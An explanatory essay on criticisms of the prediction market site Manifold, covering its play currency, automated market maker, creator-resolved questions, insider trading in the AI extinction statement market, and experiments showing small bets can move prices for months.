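# Criticisms of Manifold Markets: manipulation, large traders, creator-resolved questions and play money

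## How does Manifold work, and which of its features do critics object to?

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold, a prediction market website, in December 2021. In a prediction market, people bet on whether a future event will happen, and their bets set a price that estimates how likely the event is. Most complaints about Manifold stem from two features that distinguish it from larger real-money sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket. First, users bet a play currency, mana (Ṁ), which they can buy with dollars but cannot cash out. Second, users write the questions, and the author of a question usually decides how it came out.

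### What a price means

Most of the bets discussed here are on yes-or-no questions. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO share pays the reverse, so one of each is worth Ṁ1 in total. On an early page, Manifold illustrated the link to probability with a bet in which one person stakes $70 on an election result, another stakes $30 against it, and the winner takes the $100. These stakes imply a 70% probability of that result.

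In a market with many traders, the price moves until those who disagree with it run out of money or interest. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance values a YES share at Ṁ0.60. If the share costs Ṁ0.50, they expect to gain Ṁ0.10 on each one, so they buy and push the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% buys NO and pushes it down. The *Prediction Market FAQ* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, uses this to argue that markets are accurate. If a market were consistently worse than the best expert, anyone could get rich by betting whatever the expert said, and those bets would move the price to the expert's figure.

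The argument that incentives make prices accurate depends on having enough traders who notice an error, have the mana to correct it and are willing to do so. People who stake more also move the price further, whether or not they know more. Manifold's probabilities have still been accurate on average. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, show that as of November 2023, questions priced near 40% had resolved YES about 40% of the time. That average can hide many bad prices on individual questions.

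### Mana and the power to resolve

Every account starts with Ṁ1,000, a figure Manifold still advertised in November 2026. Manifold's FAQ lists several ways to get more. Trading profit is the main one, but users also receive Ṁ5 to Ṁ25 a day for betting on consecutive days, Ṁ5 for sharing a market, Ṁ100 a week for creating one, and Ṁ1,000 for bringing in a new user. They can also buy mana or borrow it against their existing bets. Free accounts can borrow up to the value of their equity, meaning their holdings minus what they owe, while subscribers to the most expensive membership can borrow up to three times that value. A large balance can therefore reflect good forecasting, diligence, purchased mana or some mixture of these, and traders can't tell which from a market's price.

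Manifold's other unusual choice is to let the author of a question resolve it, which means deciding how it came out and therefore who gets paid. The author may use personal judgment. On most prediction markets, the company's staff write the questions and apply the rules. In its launch announcement, Manifold gave the example "Will my date with [X] go well?", which only one person can answer. Manifold also conceded that there were "so many ways for this mechanism to go wrong", since a creator might lie, or traders might disagree with an honest verdict and have no recourse.

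In Manifold's early days, its *Community FAQ* (2022) answered "Nothing" to the question of what happens if a creator resolves a market incorrectly. Moderators can now overturn a resolution in exceptional cases, and Manifold runs some questions itself, but creators still normally resolve their own questions.

### How the market maker sets the price

Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that holds YES and NO shares in a pool and calculates prices from how many of each it holds. A stock exchange matches buyers with sellers, which works badly for a question about how somebody's date will go, because a buyer and a seller may never be around at the same time. The LessWrong essay *Designing Prediction Markets* explains that a market maker solves this problem by being ready to trade with anyone.

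Call the number of YES shares in the pool y and the number of NO shares n. For a market that opened at 50%, the price of a YES share is

n / (n + y)

A pool with few YES shares left must have sold a lot of them, so the formula makes YES expensive when YES is scarce. When a trader spends Ṁx on YES, the program goes through these steps, which Rasooly and Rozzi set out formally:

1. It converts the Ṁx into x YES shares and x NO shares. Since a pair is always worth Ṁ1, this creates no value and destroys none.
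2. It adds all of them to the pool, which now holds y + x YES shares and n + x NO shares.
3. It gives the trader just enough YES shares to bring the product of the two holdings back to what it was before, y × n. The trader receives x(n + x + y) / (n + x) shares.
4. It recalculates the price from what remains.

If a trader bets Ṁ50 on YES in a pool with 100 YES and 100 NO shares, the pool first grows to 150 of each, ignoring fees. The product of the two share counts must return to 100 × 100 = 10,000, so the pool keeps all 150 NO shares and about 67 YES shares, and the trader gets the other 83 YES shares. The price rises from 50% to 150 / (150 + 67), or about 69%. A bet worth a twentieth of a new account's starting balance has therefore moved the estimate by 19 percentage points. In a pool ten times the size, the same bet would move it by only about 2 points.

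| Shares of each kind in the pool | YES shares bought with Ṁ50 | Price after the bet | Cost of moving 50% to 55% | Cost of moving 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 83 | about 69% | about Ṁ11 | Ṁ200 |
| 1,000 | about 98 | about 52% | about Ṁ106 | Ṁ2,000 |

The bet needed to move the price by a given amount grows in proportion to the pool. It also grows steeply as the price nears 0% or 100%, and no finite bet can push the price all the way to 100%.

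The market's only defence against bad prices is that traders can profit by correcting them. Suppose the price in the small pool stands at 69% after the Ṁ50 bet, and a second trader is sure that 50% was right. Spending about Ṁ33 on NO buys 83 shares and brings the price back to exactly 50%. If the second trader is right, those shares are worth about Ṁ42 on average, for an expected profit of about Ṁ8, and the first trader has an expected loss of the same size. This defence is decent where traders are watching, but Ṁ8 is little reason to look for errors on obscure questions.

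A market's liquidity is the mana available to bet against. The question's author supplies the first of it by paying a fee to create the market, and anyone can add more later. Manifold's 2022 *Guide to Market Types* puts the fee at Ṁ100 and says that it goes into the pool, so the small pool in the example is roughly what a new question had at that time. Mana has lost much of its value since, which makes sums from different years hard to compare.

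Anyone who provides liquidity should expect to lose most of it if the market works. Suppose traders push a Ṁ100 pool from 50% to 90% and the event happens. The pool then holds 300 worthless NO shares and about 33 YES shares, so about Ṁ33 is left and the other Ṁ67 has gone to the traders as profit. Liquidity is in effect a payment for information, so question creators who care little about the answer have little reason to provide it.

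Manifold uses a more general rule, called Maniswap, for questions that open at a probability other than 50%. Under the simple rule, opening a question at 33% with Ṁ100 would leave 50 NO shares unused, because Ṁ100 makes 100 shares of each kind and the pool needs 100 YES but only 50 NO. Maniswap avoids this by holding yᵖ × n¹⁻ᵖ constant, where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool and p is the opening probability, and by calculating the price as pn / (pn + (1 − p)y). At p = 0.5, both formulas reduce to the simple ones.

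Multiple-choice questions do not get this treatment. The Manifold user Eliza complained about the result in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a post on the site. In Eliza's example, three answers stand at 80%, 10% and 10%, and when someone adds Ṁ1,000 of liquidity, the value of the pool rises by only Ṁ377. Under those rules, people who added liquidity to make prices harder to move on a thinly traded multiple-choice question could lose most of what they put in.

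### Limit orders

Traders can also place limit orders, which are standing offers to bet only at a price they name. In Manifold's example, someone who thinks humans have at most a 30% chance of reaching Mars before 2030 places an order to buy NO at 30%. When another user's YES bet would push the price above 30%, Manifold matches that bet with the order, and the price stays at 30% until the order's mana runs out.

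A standing order makes the price harder to move than it would be with the pool alone. In the earlier example of a Ṁ50 bet on YES with a pool of 100 shares, if someone has already placed an order for NO at 55%, the first Ṁ11 or so of the bet still moves the price from 50% to 55%. The remaining Ṁ39 buys about 72 YES shares from the person who placed the order, who pays about Ṁ32 for the matching NO shares. A standing order of Ṁ33 is thus enough to hold the price at 55% when it would otherwise have risen to 69%.

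Some traders place orders on both sides of the current price. In Manifold's example, a trader offers Ṁ100 for 400 YES shares at 25% and Ṁ280 for 400 NO shares at 30%. If other users fill both orders, the trader has paid Ṁ380 for shares that will pay Ṁ400 whether the answer is YES or NO, a profit of Ṁ20. Active questions attract this kind of trading. A quiet question may have no limit orders, which leaves only the question author's original fee to limit how far the next bet moves the price.

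### The case for the design

James Grugett, one of the founders, recalls that "literally everyone" they described the plan to thought it was crazy, including partners at the startup investor Y Combinator. Scott Alexander was the exception, and gave them a grant.

Their main argument was that letting creators judge their own questions allows a wider range of questions, including ones with no official answer, and takes the staff out of the process. A site whose staff approve each question will have few questions, and those will tend to be easy to judge. The launch post compares this to a drunk who searches under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Market counts support the argument. Rasooly and Rozzi counted the open markets on four sites on 16 August 2024 and found 10 on PredictIt, 312 on Kalshi, 504 on Polymarket and well over 2,000 on Manifold. Grugett says users have created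 more than 130,000 questions in total, including over 1,000 on AI safety. Many of these questions have no other public forecast, so the fair comparison is often between a rough Manifold price and no forecast at all.

Manifold's founders expected reputation to deal with dishonest market creators. Traders would avoid anyone who had resolved a market unfairly, and creators with a good record would attract more bets. A commenter on the launch post objected that nobody else can check whether a creator enjoyed a trip to Miami, so someone could cheat on questions of that kind for a long time without getting a bad reputation. Manifold agreed, but replied that personal questions attract less betting, so there is less to steal.

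Manifold uses play money, called mana, partly for legal reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), Alexander described the regulatory hurdles for real-money prediction markets in the United States as "near-impossible", and the community FAQ of the same year gives gambling law as the reason for mana. Because users did not bet cash, Manifold needed no gambling licence and newcomers needed no credit card. Manifold (2022) also defended the choice on principle, saying it did not want users to care only about monetary gain.

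Prestige is one reason users take trouble over bets that pay in tokens. The site ranks users by their earnings and shows them statistics on their accuracy, and one successful trader quoted by Rasooly and Rozzi calls doing well there "somewhat of a badge of honour". Mana could also fund donations to charity, at Ṁ100 to the dollar, and users plainly noticed what it was worth. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut mana's donation value to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold within a week.

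The best outside support for play money comes from *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), though Servan-Schreiber has run play-money markets for a living and is hardly neutral. He and two colleagues compared his own play-money market with TradeSports, a real-money one, over a season of American football. In a contest against 1,947 individual forecasters, the play-money market finished sixth and TradeSports eighth. He attributes the result to everyone starting with the same stake, which means traders can gain influence only by being right repeatedly. Manifold users also start with equal stakes, but the site then sells mana, lends it and rewards daily betting with more of it, so his result applies only partly to Manifold.

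### What critics object to

Critics say that question creators and their friends can take mana from everyone else, because creators can bet on questions they resolve themselves. Small bets move the price when a market has little liquidity and no limit orders to absorb them. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this by betting in hundreds of markets, and the effect was still visible 60 days later. Traders with far more mana than the rest, known as whales, can hold a price away from what most participants believe, or turn a market into a contest over who will spend the most. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that wealth on the site is a poor guide to whose opinion deserves weight, because people get mana by buying it or asking engaging questions as well as by forecasting well.

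## Can creators and insiders profit unfairly from questions they control?

Critics of Manifold tend to use "insider trading" for several different acts. Suppose someone asks whether a company will release an app by June. An employee who has seen the schedule can bet on that private knowledge, which pushes the price towards the correct answer. The manager who sets the schedule can bet NO and then delay the release, so the price ends up right only because the manager changed the outcome to suit the bet. The question's creator can commit fraud by betting YES and resolving it YES although no app came out. Once traders expect this, the price depends on the creator's honesty as well as on the release date. A milder form is to slant the criteria, for example by deciding after people have bet that a test version counts as a release.

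### What a creator gains by cheating

Say the author buys 400 YES shares at 25%, for Ṁ100, and the event does not happen. The author's verdict decides what those shares are worth:

| Verdict | Author receives | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| NO (the truth) | nothing | −Ṁ100 |
| N/A, which cancels the market | Ṁ100 | 0 |
| 50%, for an outcome somewhere in between | Ṁ200 | +Ṁ100 |
| YES (false) | Ṁ400 | +Ṁ300 |

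A false YES is worth Ṁ400 more to the author than the truth, and the money comes from the people who correctly bet NO.

A creator could also cheat by cancelling a market, as a Manifold user called dreev explains in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* In dreev's example, the creator asks whether aliens will arrive by Christmas, bets heavily on YES, and collects if they do. If they don't, the creator objects that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens and suggests that the fairest thing is to give everyone their money back. With the numbers above and a true chance of 25%, an honest bet breaks even on average. A creator who can always cancel instead of losing wins Ṁ300 a quarter of the time and gets the stake back otherwise, for an average profit of Ṁ75.

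### From "Nothing" to moderators

In its September 2022 FAQ, Manifold said betting on private information was "not only allowed, but encouraged", because the point of a prediction market was to uncover hidden information. Authors could also bet on their own questions. Manifold warned that people who colluded with an author would get a bad reputation, and that authors who put all their money on the right answer just before closing would look "shady". But neither practice was against the rules, and Manifold did nothing about false resolutions.

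An undated later version, from before Manifold overhauled its currency and rules in 2024, was slightly firmer. Manifold wrote that it "generally will not intervene" outside exceptional circumstances, and still described resolutions as irreversible. Moderators can now overturn resolutions, and Manifold's current FAQ lists abuse, misresolution and technical failure as grounds.

This protection is stronger when the cheating is clear. Manifold's undated guide for moderators tells them to correct a blatant misresolution, meaning one that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria, and to warn the creator. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators may comment but must leave the resolution alone. So they would reverse a YES on an app that never appeared, but probably not a YES based on a test version that a few hundred people had downloaded.

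The guide also says that creators who profit heavily from an ambiguous resolution get the benefit of the doubt and a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. For clear fraud or a repeat offence, moderators correct the resolution, or cancel the market if there is no clear answer, and report the creator to the administrators for a possible fine or ban. Manifold can ban people separately from posting, from trading, and from creating and resolving markets, so it can stop someone from resolving questions but still let them bet. The policy is weakest against first offences, because a creator who plausibly slants one ambiguous question will probably keep the profit.

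### Why creators lost the power to cancel

When a market resolves N/A, Manifold returns all stakes and takes back any profits that traders have made by selling. Suppose a trader correctly judges that the price is too low, buys 100 YES shares at 30% for Ṁ30, and sells them at 70% for Ṁ70. If the creator then cancels the market, even for an honest reason, Manifold takes back the Ṁ40 profit. A trader who has since lost that Ṁ40 elsewhere can end up with a negative balance.

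Before the 2024 pivot, creators could cancel their own markets, and Manifold tried not to penalise them for it. The pivot took this power away, and Manifold gave these clawbacks as the reason. Only moderators and staff can now resolve a market N/A, which makes the aliens trick much harder. Traders could still try a similar trick. A commenter on dreev's essay described people who notice an ambiguity, quietly bet on the side with the higher payout, and demand N/A if the creator rules against them.

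The change caused problems for creators who used N/A honestly in conditional questions such as "If I read this book, will I like it?", which they had promised to cancel if they never read the book. Manifold suggested listing every combination of outcomes as a separate answer instead. If "read it and liked it" is at 30% and "read it and didn't like it" is at 10%, the chance of liking the book if one reads it is 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%.

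### Questions only the author can judge

Moderators can't check or correct the verdict on a question such as "Will I eat pizza tonight?", whose answer only the author or close friends can know. Manifold instead normally makes such questions unranked, so profits on them do not count towards its competitive leagues. (Self-referential markets, whose outcome depends on the betting in them, are also normally unranked.) An author can get an exception by not trading, giving friends no inside advantage, and stating at the outset what concrete evidence will settle the question.

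Unranking a market removes the league points, but traders keep the mana they win. It also stops them from borrowing against their bets in that market, since Manifold lends only against bets in ranked markets. Manifold does not want to eliminate questions that their creators control. Its FAQ still recommends betting YES on one's own goals and letting others bet NO, as a source of motivation. In these markets the creator's control over the outcome is intended, and the people betting NO know about it.

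### The AI extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of leading AI companies would be among those signing it. News of the statement leaked into a Manifold market more than a week before its release. A member of Manifold's team interviewed several of the traders for *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*, which makes this the best-documented case of insider trading on the site.

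On 20 May, a user called Quinesweeper asked whether another well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month, and added similar questions for June and July. Traders who knew of no such plan soon pushed the May price from 50% down to 10%. Others knew more:

| Trader | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Quinesweeper, the author | That a statement was in preparation | Bought YES from 21 May, then sold after CAIS asked for the market's deletion |
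| Firstuserhere | At first only a suspicion; later the planned date, from people he had worked with | Kept buying YES, and stopped commenting once he knew the date |
| Hyperion and two others | The statement, its signatories and its date, by 23 May | Bought YES heavily |
| Jack, a top trader | Only what he could infer from other people's bets | Bought NO for May and YES for June and July |
| Katja Grace, a writer on AI | Had signed it and heard a rumour of the release time | Waited until it was public, then bet the price from 59% to 92% |

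Many traders worried more about fraud than about insiders. This was Quinesweeper's first market, and some feared that he would buy a lot of YES and resolve it YES whatever happened. Manifold, whose answer the previous year had been "Nothing", promised to correct a wrong resolution so that people could bet on the statement without guessing whether he was honest.

The insiders' bets did convey some information. The price rose from 10% to around 50%, and several outsiders worked out that a statement was coming. But some of the insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying shares at a low price. Someone certain of YES who buys 1,000 shares at 55% makes Ṁ450, but only Ṁ100 at 90%, so insiders could profit more by hiding what they knew as long as others kept betting NO. Insiders also flooded the comments with jokes, which convinced some users that the price was high only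 for fun. Jack was 95% sure that someone had inside information, but he misjudged the timing and lost a sizeable sum on the May question. Minutes before the news, the price was still only 59%, though several people had known the date for days.

CAIS was worried instead about an early leak, and privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. On 23 May, Quinesweeper asked Manifold whether it could delete a market at an organisation's request. Austin Chen replied that Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Manifold suggested hiding revealing comments, but warned that this might attract attention. Quinesweeper hid some comments, removed the market from public listings and changed his username. Users noticed and began to discuss it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said afterwards that an early leak could have come before the organisation had a press release ready,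 and that this would have harmed public understanding more than an accurate price helped it.

Manifold apologised for the stress but expected to go on refusing such requests. One commenter on the article supported a blanket refusal, arguing that careful observers would infer from a deletion that the market had touched on something real. Staff and moderators had not always been so strict. In another comment, someone with moderator powers recalled a technology company employee whose boss wanted a market removed. The moderator hid it from public listings and told the employee to resolve it N/A.

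### Disputed criteria and judges who bet

An honest creator can damage traders' trust as much as a dishonest one. In September 2022, the forum LessWrong set up a button that would take down its front page. The button marked Petrov Day, which commemorates a Soviet officer who judged a nuclear missile warning to be false. Manifold traders bet on what percentage of the day would pass before someone used it. The page went down within hours, while the market still stood at about 20%, so betting it down to 10% looked like a safe profit. Then it emerged that a bug had let unauthorised users press the button. LessWrong restored the page, the market's creator decided that the press didn't count, and the price climbed past 30%. The creator eventually resolved the market N/A.

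One critic, who worked in finance, concluded that traders in creator-resolved markets are predicting the judge's psychology. A member of Manifold's team replied that creator resolution works more than 95% of the time. That is a decent record, but the remaining errors still matter for unlikely events. If one verdict in twenty were wrong, a trader certain that an event would not happen should still pay up to Ṁ0.05 for a YES share, so the price could sit at 5%.

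Tighter wording is of limited help. If the Petrov question had asked about taking the page down "for the rest of the day", people who saw the outage would probably have made the same bet and lost it. Traders can ask the author what a question means, but the answer is public, so someone else may bet on it first.

When a market's creator also bets on it, a dispute over wording can become a suspicion of fraud. In a market about a possible lawsuit by Nonlinear, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, the creator held YES shares and would also judge the result. When a critic objected, the creator replied that Manifold encouraged creators to bet, and that each of several changes to the criteria had made YES less likely, against the creator's own interest. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the creator cheated. The critic still refused to bet, saying that this practice predictably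 led to unfair resolutions on Manifold and would almost certainly be illegal in a real-money market.

### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

The usual defence of insider trading is that it makes prices more accurate. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* concedes that it arguably does, but objects that it rewards people unfairly. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop a pricing rule that many prediction markets use, defended insider trading on real-money markets in an interview with Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*. "You want them trading," he said of insiders, because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions. Hanson accepts that organisations may use contracts to keep their secrets, but he sees no reason to hold traders to a stricter standard than journalists, who try to uncover those secrets. To traders who lose to insiders, he applies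 the poker rule that a player who can't spot the fool at the table is the fool and should leave.

This advice is sound for an individual, but it would cause a problem if everyone followed it, because insiders profit only if somebody bets against them. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites a study of Polymarket in which ordinary traders supplied about 70% of the volume and almost none of the information, and their losses paid the traders who made the market accurate. If ordinary traders leave, informed traders lose their reward for revealing what they know. Manifold can offer losing traders little beyond the fun of playing, so it has reason to care whether they think the game is fair.

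The same study also weakens Hanson's claim that a market needs insiders. It found likely insider trading in only 6% of Polymarket's markets and 0.2% of its volume. Most of the accuracy came from about 3% of accounts, whose owners were better at using public information. Manifold may well differ, since its users write questions about their own workplaces and friends. Hyperion said after the extinction statement that many of the site's AI markets were "heavily insider traded".

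Macey and Enriques, two law professors also writing about real-money markets, would let people trade on knowledge they hold lawfully and punish only those who break a duty of confidence. By that standard, Hyperion's bets were acceptable unless he or his source had promised to keep the statement secret. They would be much stricter about control, and would keep exchanges from listing contracts whose outcome a trader can influence. They compare such contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which the law refuses to recognise because it gives the holder a reason to want the stranger dead. One of their examples is George Santos, a former US congressman who bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address and posted misleading hints about his plans. Regulators made him give up about $17,570 in profits, fined him $17,500 and banned him from trading for three years.

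Among the large real-money sites, Kalshi bars anyone who can influence a result from betting on it, and Polymarket adopted a similar ban in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026).

On Manifold, the professors' proposal would remove most personal questions, along with any question whose author bets on it. They argue that excluding such contracts loses little because the forecasts have little value. That is less true on Manifold, where someone who asks whether they will finish their thesis may badly want to know what their friends think. Cheats on Manifold can also win only play money. It would be enough to keep the questions and stop their authors from betting on them. Manifold already asks this of authors who want a personal question to count towards its leagues, but on other questions they can still bet and then judge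 the result.

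## How easily can one trader move a price, and does the change last?

In 2022, Scott Alexander tried to manipulate a Manifold market as a test. With Austin Chen's permission, he chose a question on whether Chen would face a felony charge. Nobody had any reason to expect one, and the price stood at 4%. Alexander bet Ṁ200, then worth about $2, and pushed the price to 95%. Within 40 minutes, other traders had brought it back to 4%. In the Astral Codex Ten FAQ, where he rounds the starting price to 5%, he cites the test as evidence that special interests would struggle to manipulate prediction markets.

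The traders who corrected the price could expect to win most of Alexander's Ṁ200, because at 95% a NO share cost Ṁ0.05 and was worth about Ṁ0.96. The mispricing was also obvious. Alexander himself called the example weak, because a real manipulator might move the price by only a few points or make several small bets. The market was busy by Manifold's standards, with 78 traders at a later count.

### A small push in 817 markets

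Rasooly and Rozzi tested the subtler kind of manipulation. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. They bought YES in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought NO in another until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. They then recorded every price hourly for 30 days. Because the assignment was random, news about the events should affect the YES and NO groups equally, so any lasting gap between their prices comes from the bets.

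They bet only in markets that had at least 10 traders, had been open for at least a week and would stay open for another 30 days. They also left out any market where moving the price by 5 points would cost more than Ṁ200. The remaining markets had 27 traders on average, and the most common topic was artificial intelligence.

| Time since the bets | Gap between the two pushed groups | Share of the gap undone |
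|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders pushed back, mostly in the first week, but more than half of the change remained two months later. Rasooly and Rozzi had expected much less of it to survive. Their preregistered plan, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability*, set a sample large enough to detect a gap of 3 points after a week, and they found one more than twice that size. They added the 60-day reading later, after seeing how strong the 30-day result was. The 60-day figure is the least precise, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, but it is clearly above zero. Some of the fall by then came from 46 markets having resolved rather than from traders correcting errors. In the other 771 markets, the gap was 5.9 points.

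How much traders undid in the first week depended on the market:

| Markets compared | Share of the gap undone in a week |
|---|---|
| More traders / fewer traders | 33% / 17% |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours / none | 51% / 19% |
| Higher total volume / lower total volume | 31% / 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus / not on Metaculus | 47% / 23% |

As one would expect, prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, more recent trading or a matching question on Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines people's predictions without betting and so gives traders a second opinion on the price. Only the difference for recent trading passes the usual test of statistical significance, though the one for number of traders just misses it. Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign traders to markets at random, so busy markets may recover faster for some other reason. Even in the quarter of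 markets with the most traders, 56 on average, a week of trading undid only 37% of the price change.

### Why a small push can outlast a large one

The reward for correcting an error shrinks much faster than the error does. Suppose a pool has 1,000 shares of each kind and a trader is certain that the right price is 50%. If someone has pushed the price to 55%, the trader must stake about Ṁ95 to bring it back, for an expected profit of about Ṁ5, which was worth five cents at the time of the experiment. If someone has pushed the price to 90%, an error eight times as large, the trader must stake about Ṁ667, for an expected profit of about Ṁ667, over 130 times as much as in the first case.

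Few traders are certain, however. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance may see a price of 55% and conclude that other people know something. Rasooly and Rozzi describe this with a simple rule:

new belief = λ × market price + (1 − λ) × old belief

Here λ is the weight that the trader gives to the price, from 0 to 1. If a manipulator pushes the price to 55%, a trader who started at 50% and has a λ of 0.4 moves to 52%, and so has less reason to bet against the new price.

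In one simulated market, 11 traders each had Ṁ100, and their beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55% and then left. Even when traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, they undid only 40% of the push, because they had little mana and disliked risk. They undid less when they relied more on the price, 16% at λ = 0.8 and none at λ = 1, where everyone believed whatever the price was. With 61 traders who ignored the price, 82% of the push was undone.

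Alexander's bet moved a market on a felony charge from 4% to 95%, but the effect vanished within the hour, while pushes of 5 points lasted for months. The difference would make sense if traders didn't believe such a large jump. Nobody has properly tested this explanation, though it is a good one. Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that very large pushes fade faster, but they tried only one size in their main experiment, and Alexander tried one large push in one market.

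Few people will work hard for five cents' worth of mana, which could explain why price changes last. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this explanation after Manifold introduced sweepcash, a currency redeemable for dollars. From December 2024 to February 2025, they pushed prices in 110 sweepcash markets up or down by 4 points, spending an average of $15.72 per market. They had too few markets to leave some alone for comparison. The 8-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 after six days, when Manifold's decision to end sweepcash cut the experiment short.

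Sweepcash traders closed about 42% of the gap in six days, while mana traders closed 25% in a week. But the sweepcash markets were also somewhat more active. Among markets with any trading in the previous 24 hours, mana traders closed more of the gap, 51% against 43%. The samples are too small to rank the two currencies, but they suggest that the number of people watching a market matters more than which currency they trade in, and that real money alone would not have made Manifold's prices hard to move.

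### What the experiment leaves open

The entry rules excluded markets with fewer than 10 traders, where a manipulated price would probably last longest, and the deepest markets, which cost more than Ṁ200 to move, so the results are not direct evidence about either. Rasooly and Rozzi think they understated the danger in the markets they did study, because they bet only once in each and always by the same amount. A determined manipulator could bet again whenever the price slipped back, vary the size of the bets and leave persuasive comments. But manipulators want an audience, and questions with an audience tend to have more traders.

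They measured what happened to prices, and did not test whether the forecasts got worse. A small push reduces accuracy only slightly on average. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0. If an event has a 50% chance, a forecast of 50% has an expected error of 0.25, and a forecast of 55% has one of 0.2525. A 5-point push matters far more to someone comparing options that are only a few points apart.

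### How rich must a whale be?

Someone with enough mana can keep betting after others correct the price. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one whale who bet toward a price about 10 points too high. The whale needed around 40% of all the money in the market to cause what they considered a meaningful error.

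A simplified version of their model shows why. Each bettor trades in proportion to their money and to the distance between the price and their own estimate. Trading settles down when buying and selling cancel out, which happens at

price = (1 − s) × true probability + s × whale's estimate

where s is the whale's share of the money. A whale with 40% of the money who says 60% when the truth is 50% therefore moves the price to 54%. The error is always the whale's share multiplied by the whale's own mistake, so a whale can also get a large effect by betting on a more extreme price.

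The simulation is less reassuring than it looks beside the field experiment, in which bets of under Ṁ200 moved prices for months. Every simulated bettor receives new information and reconsiders at every step, so those holding the other 60% of the money are always working against the whale. On Manifold, people who have forgotten about a question don't bet to correct its price. In a quiet market, a user with a few hundred mana may well hold 40% of what anyone is willing to bet.

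Smart and colleagues also let bettors copy the market price. Mild copying hardly slowed the recovery from a whale with 30% of the money. When bettors relied on the price alone, the error faded more slowly and the price swung back and forth. Well-informed bettors earned more when a whale was present, which supports the argument that manipulators end up paying other people to make a market accurate. That only works if traders can profit from correcting the price, which they can't do on some Manifold questions.

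### The running-mate market

In summer 2024, before Kamala Harris chose a running mate, a popular Manifold market listed possible candidates and let traders bet on whether she would win the US presidential election with each one. Manifold would cancel the bets on everyone she didn't pick. A LessWrong post, *How I Learned to Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, explains what was wrong with this.

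If traders know that Harris won't choose someone, they know they will get their stakes back, minus fees, whatever price they bet at. So they can't profit by correcting a silly price. The incentive is almost as weak for a candidate with a small chance. Suppose a correction would earn Ṁ10 on average if Harris picked that candidate, and the chance of that is 2%. The expected profit is then Ṁ0.20, which is less than the fee. That leaves the price to people who enjoy seeing their favourite do well and don't mind a small loss.

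Somebody had pushed Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, down to 38%. The post's author thought this implausible and bet Ṁ140 to bring her back to 44%, which was Harris's overall chance of winning. That much mana cost between 14 and 20 cents. The author expected to get back all but about Ṁ3 after the cancellation, so the expected cost was less than half a cent. Manifold's politics newsletter then spent four paragraphs on Whitmer as a viable choice and cited the market as evidence. The author's bet was still holding her price up when the newsletter came out.

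The author was trying to fix a bad price, but someone who wanted publicity for Whitmer could have made the same bet. Matt Yglesias, a political columnist, had also cited the market to argue that Harris should court Republicans opposed to Donald Trump. The newsletter's writer replied under the post that using the market this way had been "sloppy", though he had already believed Whitmer had about those odds. But the market's creator thought most of the prices were sensible and pointed out that Yglesias had told readers to take them seriously but not literally.

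Commenters suggested calculating the answer from ordinary questions instead, much as Manifold recommends for other conditional questions. Suppose traders put the chance that Harris picks a particular person at 8% and the chance that she picks them and wins at 4%, which implies a 50% chance of winning with that person. Small errors can change this result a lot, so if the second figure should be 2%, her chance is 25%. Most traders who know this would rather use their mana elsewhere than pay Ṁ0.96 for a NO share and wait months to gain Ṁ0.04.

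Real money doesn't fix this either. Another commenter recalled that on Betfair, a large betting exchange, the implied chances of unlikely nominees in the 2016 US election ranged from 0% to 100%. The flaw matters much less when the condition is likely to be met. For example, a question about border crossings if a given party wins the presidency has perhaps an even chance of counting, so traders still have a reason to price it accurately.

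### Extinction questions

Critics also complain that a few very rich users keep prices wherever they want on some long-term questions, often about whether AI will wipe out humanity. Those who buy YES on that question will almost certainly lose their mana, because nobody will be alive to collect if they are right. They may accept this loss to draw attention to the risk.

Traders who think such a price is too high can buy NO, but they earn very little. If a question about extinction by 2050 stands at 10%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.90 and pays Ṁ1 in about 24 years, a return of roughly 0.4% a year. Alexander makes the general point in the Astral Codex Ten FAQ that if the stock market returns 5% a year, it isn't worth correcting a 4% error on a question that takes a year to resolve. Traders who think the price is too low and buy YES lose even if they are right, because they can't collect after an extinction.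 The price of an extinction question therefore mostly reflects who is willing to lose mana on it.

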